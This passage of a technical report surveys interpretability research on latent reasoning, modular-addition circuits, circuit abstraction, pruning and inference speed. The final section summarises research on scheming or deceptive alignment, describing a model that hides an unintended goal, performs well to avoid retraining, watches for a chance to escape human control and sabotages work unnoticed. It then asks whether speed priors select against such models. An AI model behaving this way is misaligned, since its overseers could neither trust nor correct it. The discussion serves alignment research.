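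| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a given number | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Recall a name, then give its last letter | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The logit lens gave evidence that DeepSeek V3 solved the chained equations in stages. Without filler dots, the model worked through the chain in a single pass at the answer position, and the earlier values appeared in earlier layers than the answer. With filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots.

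Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps, so these gains are consistent with the earlier proof that filler cannot replace written steps when a chain is too long for the model's layers. The dots carry information that affects the answer. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored activations at the dots with those from another question, the other question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's predictions, but the model gave that answer in only 6 per cent of cases.

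Most of the evidence on newer models is behavioural. Kimi K2.5 solved 31 per cent of the equation problems with its reasoning switched off and no filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues also cite tests by Greenblatt in which 300 filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 per cent. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handles elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones, but written reasoning still clearly improves results.

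None of these behavioural results shows which layers do the computation. The circuit-level evidence comes from older or smaller models, so it may not describe the most capable models of 2026. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and the models studied by Yao and colleagues and by Liang and Pan are tiny by current standards.

### Why the findings differ

Training data probably explains part of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues trained their models on thousands of multi-hop questions, which are much rarer in ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested generally pretrained models with questions that required them to follow one link in a text and then retrieve a birth year. Most scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored higher, at about 50 per cent, and adding 500 tokens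 of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and found that later steps used later layers, at least in the four examples they examined. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic made little difference. The architecture therefore allows staged computation, but general pretraining may not lead models to learn it, and brief fine-tuning may not be enough to change the circuits a model already has.

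The expected effect may also be small. In the chained lookups that Sanford and colleagues studied, each extra layer doubled the number of lookups a model could chain, so going from two hops to four would take only one more layer. A shift of that size would be hard to detect with 20 questions in a model with dozens of layers. Problems that a model can split into parallel parts, such as adding 36 and 59, need not use more layers.

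Layer skipping measures changes in a layer's whole contribution, so it could miss a few features that represent Texas. Attribution graphs can isolate those features, but only on prompts where the method works. A more decisive experiment would apply the patching used by Yao and colleagues to a large pretrained model, on two-hop and four-hop questions that it reliably answers without written reasoning. If the model works in stages, changing the third person or place in a four-hop chain should matter in later layers than changing the first.

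## Can a circuit be described independently of architecture and hardware?

The language models in the previous section differ in size and layout, so researchers need a description that fits all of them to compare what they compute. They can describe an algorithm without naming a network's layers or the chip that runs it. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

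### Four levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, how it computes it, and what physically carries out the computation. For a neural network, these are the mapping, the algorithm and the circuit. The same weights can run on many devices, so it is useful to add a fourth level for the multiplications, additions and memory transfers that a particular chip performs.

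### Testing an algorithm against a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general way to test the hypothesis that a network implements a given algorithm. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, in which each variable depends on others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching interventions inside the network.

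Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it first computes a + b and then adds c. The test has three steps:

1. Choose the part of the network that is supposed to hold a + b.
2. Work out what the algorithm predicts. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, replace a + b with the value it has for inputs 4, 5 and 9. The algorithm then gives 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but copy in the chosen part's activation from its run on 4, 5 and 9. Check whether the output is 12.

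This is activation patching with a precise prediction. If the chosen part held b + c instead, the output would be 1 + 14 = 15. Researchers repeat the swap with many inputs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this share as its measure of faithfulness. If they agree every time, the algorithm is what *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls an exact abstraction of the network, at least for the interventions tried.

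The test needs a limit on how researchers match parts of the network to the proposed algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, without such a limit and under mild assumptions, any circuit with the right outputs counts as an implementation of the algorithm, because the matching itself can do the missing computation.

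### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the best-studied case of two circuits for one mapping. Researchers call the angle-addition circuit that emerges during grokking the Clock. It multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other to get the coordinates of the summed angle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an alternative that begins with the same circle but averages the two points. For 9 + 5 on a clock face with 12 positions, it works as follows:

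1. The number 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5). Their average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at an angle of 210 degrees, 0.5 from the centre.
2. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or position 2.

The average of 1 and 1 lies at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210, and doubling 30 also gives 60. All pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre. The region for each answer is therefore a pair of opposite slices, which gives the circuit its name.

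An MLP can double the angle approximately by using absolute values. If the average is (x, y), the new coordinates are

new x = |x| − |y|

new y = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

In the example they are 0.18 and 0.35, which gives an angle of about 63 degrees, and position 2 is still the closest. Each absolute value takes two MLP units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this calculation in a trained network.

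The average's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If the circle has p positions, it is

length = |cos(π(a − b)/p)|

The average of two opposite points on the clock face is at the centre, so its length is zero. The pairs 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 therefore have the same average, although their answers are 2 and 0. An odd p has no exact opposites, but with p = 59, the average of two numbers 29 apart is still only 0.027 from the centre.

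Other frequencies can rescue these pairs. On a circle where each unit is k/p of a full turn, the length is |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. With k = 2 and p = 59, numbers 29 apart are almost neighbours, and the length is nearly 1. The logit that each circuit gives to a possible answer c is

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

To find the Pizza in practice, Zhong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, keeping its attention weights constant so attention could not multiply the inputs. When they isolated each of three circles in the embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. With only one circle left, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs. With three circles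 it reached 91.4 per cent, while a standard transformer with three circles made no errors.

The constant-attention network had also learned a second circle for each of the three, with every number at twice its original angle. Doubling the angles brings opposite points together, so these extra circles cover the pairs on which the first three fail. But they contributed little to the final predictions, and alone they gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy.

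### Attention strength and width

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much a network could use attention. At an attention rate of 0 the weights were constant, at 1 they were those of an ordinary transformer, and in between they were a mixture of the two. To classify the results, the researchers used two measures:

- Gradient symmetry compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses should be identical. Their similarity was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the standard one.
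- Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the right answer's logit depends mainly on how far apart the inputs are, as in the Pizza, and higher if it does not. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

One-layer networks learned the Pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the Clock algorithm at high ones. The change between them was sharp, and it came at a higher rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is still a single number.

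These results cover only networks whose embeddings form circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' accurate one-layer transformers passed their strict test for it. Among networks with two to four layers, no more than 12 per cent passed. In other one-layer transformers, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out those algorithms in detail.

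### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem allows a calculation with a large modulus to be split into calculations with smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so one can add 50 and 51 modulo 91 as follows:

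1. Modulo 7, the numbers are 1 and 2, and their sum is 3.
2. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, and their sum is 10.
3. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 is 10, so the answer is 10.

A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate remainders. Suppose a unit's response to a number a is cos(2π × 11a/66). The wave repeats every six numbers, so the unit responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. If the modulus is 67 instead, the wave only approximately repeats, with a response of 1 to 0 and 0.996 to 6. The unit still picks out a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency picks out different groups, and the right answer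 is the number that best fits all of them.

They also prove how many frequencies are enough if a network chooses them at random. Let n be the modulus and m the number of frequencies, each of which adds a cosine to the logits. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δ × m if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of n = 113 and eight for n = 1,130. The number needed grows logarithmically with the modulus. Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 used five frequencies.

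The evidence comes from MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Sine waves fitted the first-layer units closely, and in many settings replacing the units with the fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. Later layers of transformers often needed a more complex formula. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

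The one clear exception is MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learned about n/2 frequencies, far more than log n. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### A finding or a choice of level?

McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that can be implemented in different ways. Their analogy is a graph search that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. Multiplying coordinates and taking absolute values can both implement the same template, so whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on the level of detail we choose.

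The template still makes claims that experiments can refute. For example, the number of frequencies could have grown linearly, as it does in the exceptional MLPs. The claim about approximate cosets is less informative because any unit that follows a sine wave satisfies the definition, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. The real finding is that the units follow sine waves.

Many of the same researchers later argued that the two circuits do not differ even in detail. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each network, they looked at the inputs to all the MLP units that shared a frequency. A Clock should place these inputs on a circle, with one point for each sum. Both networks instead produced the filled disc expected from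 averages, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The units in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

This result challenges the account of how ordinary transformers add angles, but it does not explain why distance affects the two networks' outputs so differently. Both networks may begin with averages, with the standard transformer compensating for the short ones later. Comparing the networks before the MLP would then give a different result from comparing them after it.

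An MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side differs from both. It keeps the numbers on separate circles, which takes four dimensions per frequency instead of two. It counts as the same abstract algorithm as the others, but it needs twice the width at this step.

According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a useful definition of "the same interpretation" has to specify a level of detail. All networks with the same input-output mapping are equivalent if each is described as a single step, but only identical networks are equivalent if the description includes every weight. For levels between these extremes, the paper proposes a test that does not require knowing the algorithm. The test creates variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, then checks whether a variant's internal vectors are more similar to the original model's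 than to another model's. The score is near 1 if the comparison cannot distinguish the two models and near 0 if it always can.

The paper tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 implementations, all with over 96 per cent accuracy. The average score was 0.43 between algorithms in the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. On indirect object identification (IOI), the score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families. Researchers therefore choose the level, but they can test whether two networks match at that level.

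### Cores shared by different models

Another approach is to look for what stays the same when training produces different weights. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searches for directions along which a layer's activations vary strongly between inputs and also affect the output. These directions form a core if the model still works when only they remain and performs near chance when they are removed.

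Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on a Markov chain with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each model had a three-dimensional core within the layer's 64 dimensions. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, yet a linear change of coordinates made them match almost perfectly. The rule that moved each core from one token to the next had nearly the same eigenvalues as the Markov chain. Eigenvalues describe how a linear rule stretches, shrinks or rotates vectors, and they do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

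This match may be due more to the task than to the algorithm. Four states need at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, and any vector that encodes the current state linearly would follow the chain's eigenvalues. Two networks could compute such a vector through different steps and still have matching cores.

The experiment on addition modulo 53 is more useful for comparing the resources circuits need to run. When the networks grokked, they formed cores that rotate numbers around circles. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of circles approached 26, the maximum for this modulus. About the same number of dimensions still sufficed for the task, so the extra ones were redundant. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after grokking, the cores remained compact.

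A penalty on weights can make a circuit wider because spreading an algorithm over more circles can lower the norm, as in Varma and colleagues' theory, where several circuits share the computation. The same algorithm can therefore have a small norm and a large width, or the reverse.

Schiffman also found related cores in six language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. A single direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. In one case, reversing it after "The key next to the cabinets" reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. For IOI, every model had one core at the repeated name and another at the final word. A linear map between the two cores, taken from one model and translated to another, predicted on average 60 per cent of the change at the final word when the core at the repeated name was altered.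 The second model's own map predicted 77 per cent. These results show that models hold similar information at similar points, but not which steps produce it. Schiffman notes that necessity, sufficiency and control do not fully describe a mechanism.

### Turning transformers back into programs

A program can list a circuit's steps. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer: selecting positions, averaging values from them, and applying a function at each position. Tracr compiles such programs into transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, from small transformers they trained in the usual way to RASP programs.

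Huang and colleagues' method first rewrites the whole network as a program, with separate variables for the different paths through the layers. The translation is exact if a linear formula can replace layer normalisation, the step that rescales vectors to a standard size. The method then removes lines that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices with simple instructions such as "select positions whose token matches this one". They count a program as successful if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

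Two networks that find the most frequent character in a string, one with one layer and the other with four, were translated into programs. The initial programs had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively. Both shrank to three lines, which average the tokens and use each character's share as its logit. The algorithm needs only one attention step, but the larger network still runs all four of its layers.

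Other programs match circuits that researchers had found by different methods. The program for copying a string that has no repeated tokens is the induction algorithm. The sorting program favours the smallest number above the current one and then sharpens the result, much like the single-stage models of Gatmiry and colleagues. Each program works for inputs of any length up to the model's maximum, unlike a circuit that lists connections between positions.

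The same mapping can also yield different programs. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, one program stored a table with an entry for every possible three-token sequence, which would be 17,576 entries for a 26-letter alphabet. Another program used only attention and no such table.

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model stayed accurate on the longer inputs, and on none of the three where no model did. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, it succeeded for nine of the 14 where a model stayed accurate and for none of the other three. These results support the idea that models that generalise to longer inputs often implement short programs, though the five failures among the 14 languages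 show that the link is imperfect. Huang and colleagues also think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program.

### Stating costs without naming a device

The table compares the hardware-independent operation counts of the Clock and the Pizza when they use the formulas above to compute the coordinates of the answer on one circle. Each addition, subtraction, multiplication and absolute value counts as one operation, and scaling by a constant doesn't count.

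| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4 multiplications, 2 additions or subtractions | 6 additions or subtractions, 4 absolute values |
| Work | 6 | 10 |
| Depth | 2 | 4 |
| Width | 4 | 4 |
| Length of the result | Always 1 | Nearly 0 for some pairs |

The two circuits share an abstract algorithm but differ in work and depth. The Clock appears to need less computation only because multiplication counts as one operation. An MLP with ordinary units can compute absolute values exactly, but it needs many units to approximate the product of two inputs.

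A circuit's resource requirements also include precision, the number of digits available for each value. With p = 59, the shortest Pizza averages have a length of 0.027. Rounding each coordinate to one decimal place moves them to the centre and loses the answer, while a Clock result keeps its length of 1. The Pizza therefore needs either more precise values or more circles. The program that finds the most frequent character has a similar limit. If it rounds each share to the nearest 1/256, a lead of one occurrence can disappear once the string has more than 256 characters.

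Circuit descriptions of this kind usually assume exact arithmetic, where regrouping a sum doesn't change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two devices that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the same weights.

Measuring a circuit by its depth also assumes unlimited parallelism. For addition modulo 53, the Clock needs 6 operations with one circle and 156 with all 26, not counting those that combine the circles into logits. The depth remains 2, provided that 104 multiplications can happen at once and every value is available wherever an operation needs it.

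## Does a smaller circuit make a model run faster?

A smaller circuit does not by default make a model run faster. An ordinary, "dense" transformer runs every layer and uses every weight for each token, regardless of which components matter for the answer. For four tasks, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits that leave out between 96.4 and 98.8 per cent of the edges, but the model takes as long to run as before.

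Leaving out an edge does not shrink any of the model's matrices. A head multiplies the residual stream by its matrices once, and removing one earlier component's output from the stream does not make that multiplication smaller. A component can be removed only when the circuit uses none of its outgoing edges.

### The minimum time per token

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, each a 16-bit number that takes up two bytes, so the weights occupy 14 gigabytes. To produce a token, the chip has to move all of them from its main memory to its arithmetic units. If the memory delivers 2 terabytes a second, this takes

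14 gigabytes / 2,000 gigabytes per second = 0.007 seconds

A single user therefore waits at least 7 milliseconds per token, whether the relevant circuit uses 5 per cent of the edges or all of them. Removing a quarter of the layers removes about a quarter of the weights and lowers the minimum wait to about 5.25 milliseconds.

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 14 billion operations. Gao and colleagues put the speed of matrix arithmetic on Nvidia's H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations a second. If we round that to 1,000 trillion, the operations take 0.014 milliseconds, one five-hundredth of the reading time. Halving the number of operations would save this user almost no time unless it also reduced the memory traffic.

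The balance changes when a chip serves many users at once. It can read each weight once and apply it to a whole batch of tokens, one from each user. Reading the weights still takes 7 milliseconds, but the arithmetic grows with the batch and takes equally long at 500 users. Beyond that point, fewer operations do mean less time. A long prompt has a similar effect even for one user, because the model processes the prompt's tokens together. (The example leaves out the keys and values of earlier tokens, which add memory traffic for every user.)

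Parallel execution also affects speed, as in the parity example. A layer's heads run in parallel, so removing a few may leave some arithmetic units idle without making the layer finish sooner, while removing a whole layer shortens the sequence of steps.

### Scattered zeros and whole blocks

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever they seem unimportant, while structured pruning removes whole heads, MLP units or layers.

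Scattered zeros save little time because current chips handle matrices in rectangular tiles. Recent Nvidia chips, as Gao and colleagues describe them, copy a tile of neighbouring numbers into fast on-chip memory, multiply it on Tensor Cores (units specialised for matrix multiplication), and write the result back. They could skip a tile only if every weight in it were zero. A tile of 128 by 256 has 32,768 weights. If 90 per cent of them are zero, in random places, about 3,300 are still non-zero. Even if only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, the tile contains about 33 of them, so hardly any tiles are empty.

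Software can instead pick out the non-zero weights and multiply them on the chip's general-purpose units. On the H100, these units run at about 60 trillion operations a second, roughly a sixteenth of the Tensor Cores' speed. On arithmetic speed alone, this should be faster once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are non-zero. Gao and colleagues found it faster only below 1 per cent, presumably because fetching scattered numbers takes extra time.

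A compromise is to require at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring weights. Tensor Cores can use this pattern to double the speed of the arithmetic in theory, but Gao and colleagues generally measured a smaller gain. They argue that even specially designed chips could not make scattered nonzero weights as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring needed to send any weight to any arithmetic unit takes up space on the chip.

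Removing weights does not necessarily make circuits smaller either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares a vision transformer, which classifies images, with pruned versions of itself. In the original model, the smallest circuits that met the study's target used 9.2 per cent of the nodes. With 90 per cent of the weights removed, they used about 3.3 percentage points more. With 70 per cent removed, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

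Structured pruning leaves smaller matrices that are still dense, so ordinary chips can run the model faster, provided that the software deletes the pruned parts. CircuitKIT, the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, first sets the chosen heads and MLP components to zero, which leaves the size of the matrices and the number of operations unchanged. The model performs fewer operations only once the toolkit exports a new version without those components.

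### Removing layers

Removing whole layers reduces depth, work and memory traffic together. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested how many layers models could lose. They looked for a block of n consecutive layers that hardly changes the residual stream, using the angle between the vector that enters the block and the one that leaves it:

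distance = angle in degrees / 180

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0.5 means they are at right angles. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest distance, joined the layers on either side, and briefly retrained the model to repair the join.

As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. It fell after 45 to 55 per cent of the layers were removed from the Llama 2 models, 35 per cent from Mistral 7B, 25 per cent from Phi-2 and about 20 per cent from the Qwen models. The removable layers were mostly in the second half of each model, which fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that later layers mainly refine the current prediction.

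The deletions that left MMLU accuracy flat still made the models worse in other ways. Loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed.

Later work found the same contrast in newer models. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the pruned models on answers written by the original ones. A pruned Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90 per cent of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks that require a written solution or summary. Retraining all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems, a much more favourable test, still left a large gap. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

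| Model | Original | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | not reported | 11.3 |

Much longer retraining may not be enough either. Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 with half the layers, was trained on about 94 billion more tokens after pruning. It scored 23.9 per cent on GSM8K, about half its unpruned counterpart's score. Shrestha and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because Minitron's developers used a different pruning method and different data.

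Shrestha and colleagues also tested the effect of removing single layers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 short problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing some of the middle layers lowered accuracy sharply, so the damage wasn't limited to writing long solutions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing layer 23 caused many more unbalanced brackets in code, but news summaries stayed largely intact. A layer that seems redundant on one task can therefore be an essential part of the circuit for another.

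Reasoning models are especially sensitive to losing layers. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, letting each write between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning before answering. Accuracy normally rises with the number of tokens. Qwen3-8B largely kept this benefit with one layer removed but lost it with two or three removed, and s1.1-7B was badly impaired with only one removed. Retraining on up to 10,000 worked solutions did not restore the benefit. Removing two of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers saves at most about 6 per cent of the time per token.

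The pruned models often got stuck in loops, writing the same deduction or the same doubt over and over. These loops also add time, because the time to reach an answer is the time per token times the number of tokens. A model that takes a quarter less time per token but writes a third more tokens saves no time (0.75 × 4/3 = 1).

### Early exit

Layer removal skips the same layers for every token. With early exit, the model checks its prediction partway through the layers and stops if the prediction already looks certain, so it would use fewer layers for an obvious next word than for a difficult one. Gromov and colleagues suggest that early exit during training might make models use their layers more evenly, citing a 2024 method by Elhoushi and colleagues, but they do not test this idea.

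The saving depends on how many users share the chip. Suppose 60 per cent of tokens can stop halfway. For one user, the average time per token falls by 30 per cent, not counting the time the checks take. If a chip processes eight users' tokens together, it can avoid reading the later layers only when all eight tokens stop early. If the tokens are independent, that happens in 0.6⁸, or about 1.7 per cent, of steps, so almost the whole saving disappears when memory traffic limits the speed.

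Early exit also leaves later tokens without some of the keys and values they normally attend to, because the skipped layers don't compute them. The layer-skipping results of Csordás and colleagues suggest that these gaps might do little harm in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, but those experiments involved skipping one layer at a time, while early exit would skip many together.

### Pruning guided by circuits

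Circuit discovery might improve structured pruning by showing which components a task needs. Seth and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. They zeroed 30 per cent of the attention heads and MLP blocks, choosing them by circuit scores, by ordinary pruning criteria or at random. The ordinary criteria were:

- magnitude, which removes the parts with the smallest weights;
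- Wanda, which also takes into account how large the inputs to those weights usually are;
- Taylor, which uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would rise without each part.

The table shows what share of the original accuracy each pruned model kept, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. The unpruned model answered 75.5 per cent of the questions correctly and had a perplexity of 11.

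| Selection method | Type | Accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Ordinary | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | Control | 51.9% | about 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | Ordinary | 50.1% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | Ordinary | 50.1% | about 13,000 |

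Three of the five circuit methods clearly beat magnitude, Wanda and random choice, but none matched Taylor on the task. On Wikipedia text, the three EAP-family methods beat Taylor. The bottom five models got less than half of the questions right, which is worse than chance. Every perplexity in the table is more than three times the original, so even the best models lost much of their general ability.

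Selection methods that found more faithful circuits, as measured by patching tests, tended to keep less accuracy after pruning (a rank correlation of −0.78 across ten methods). One possible reason is that patching compares two prompts, so it overlooks components that do the same necessary job on both, and the model fails when pruning removes them. This can't be the whole explanation, because CD-T does not compare prompts and also did badly.

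These results come from one model, one task and one run per method. In Seth and colleagues' wider tests, faithfulness and retained accuracy were positively related on some tasks and negatively related on others. They report no running times for the pruned models, so the experiment compares accuracy at a fixed amount of pruning but doesn't show how much faster the models became.

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, reduces memory traffic without removing any components. In the example above, 4-bit weights would lower the minimum from 7 to 1.75 milliseconds per token. Seth and colleagues used circuit scores to choose which components to keep at higher precision, and reduced the rest to 3-bit weights. This did not do significantly worse than treating all components alike, but they do not report a clear advantage.

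### Translating costs into time

Depth, work and memory traffic each set a minimum for the running time:

time ≥ the largest of
- successive steps × time per step
- operations / operations per second
- bytes moved / bytes per second

A model's speed is limited by its depth, the number of operations it performs, and its memory traffic. Which limit applies depends on the device, but adding parallel hardware can't reduce the minimum time set by depth. Suppose that the 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with five successive steps each, and that starting and finishing a step takes at least 5 microseconds. The table compares the three limits, in milliseconds per token on the same illustrative chip, for this model and for one with the same number of layers but only 7 million parameters.

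| Case | Depth | Operations | Memory traffic | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one user | 0.8 | 0.014 | 7 | Memory traffic |
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 users | 0.8 | 14 | 7 | Operations |
| 7 million parameters, one user | 0.8 | 0.000014 | 0.007 | Depth |

Deleting half the heads and MLP units in every layer would roughly halve the time in the first two cases and barely reduce it in the third. Deleting half the layers would roughly halve the time in all three.

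## Does training favour circuits that compute less?

A model with a small circuit usually takes as long to answer as one with a large circuit, but alignment researchers have another reason to ask whether training favours less computation. They worry about a model that has a goal its developers did not intend, and that behaves well in training only to keep training from changing that goal. Researchers call this scheming or deceptive alignment. Such a model would have to do its task and also some extra reasoning, which Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, divides into three kinds:

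- deciding that doing well in training serves the hidden goal;
- checking whether the time has come to escape human control;
- optionally, sabotaging its work in the meantime without getting caught.

An honest model needs none of this, so a bias towards less computation might select against scheming even if honest and scheming models behaved identically in training.

### Speed, simplicity and circuit priors

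A learning method's prior is its preference among procedures that fit the training data equally well. A simplicity prior favours procedures with a short description. Carlsmith notes that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the procedure down.

Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He proposed that all outputs that take longer than a time t to compute should together have a probability inversely proportional to t, so doubling t halves it. The length of a program still counts. The probability of an output x is at most 2 to the power −Kt(x), where

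Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time)

among all programs that produce x. Suppose one program has 20 bits and takes 1,024 steps, and another has 26 bits and takes four. The first scores 20 + 10 = 30 and the second 26 + 2 = 28, so the longer but faster program sets the limit. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, proposes the speed prior as a computable alternative to the best-known simplicity prior, which no program can calculate. The speed prior is still impractical to use directly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that no algorithm computes it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

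Alignment researchers use the term more loosely, for any preference for procedures that take less computation. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, includes priors on circuits as well as on programs:

| Prior | What it favours | Related cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A short description | None of those defined earlier |
| Speed | Few steps, either on average or on the slowest input | Work, on a machine that takes one step at a time |
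| Circuit size | Few gates in total | Work |
| Circuit depth | A short longest chain of gates | Depth |

A prior on size and a prior on depth can rank the same circuits differently. For the parity of 16 bits, the chain and the balanced tree have 15 gates each, so a prior on size ranks them equally, but a prior on depth favours the tree because it is shallower.

### The argument that speed disfavours deception

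An anonymous essay, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), compares three programs that perform equally well in training. The honest program stores a description of what training rewards and pursues it. The simple deceptive program stores only a very simple hidden goal, so on every task it must work out again that it should do well and what doing well means. The fast deceptive program stores both goals and checks each time whether it is still in training.

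| Program | Description length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Medium | Shortest |
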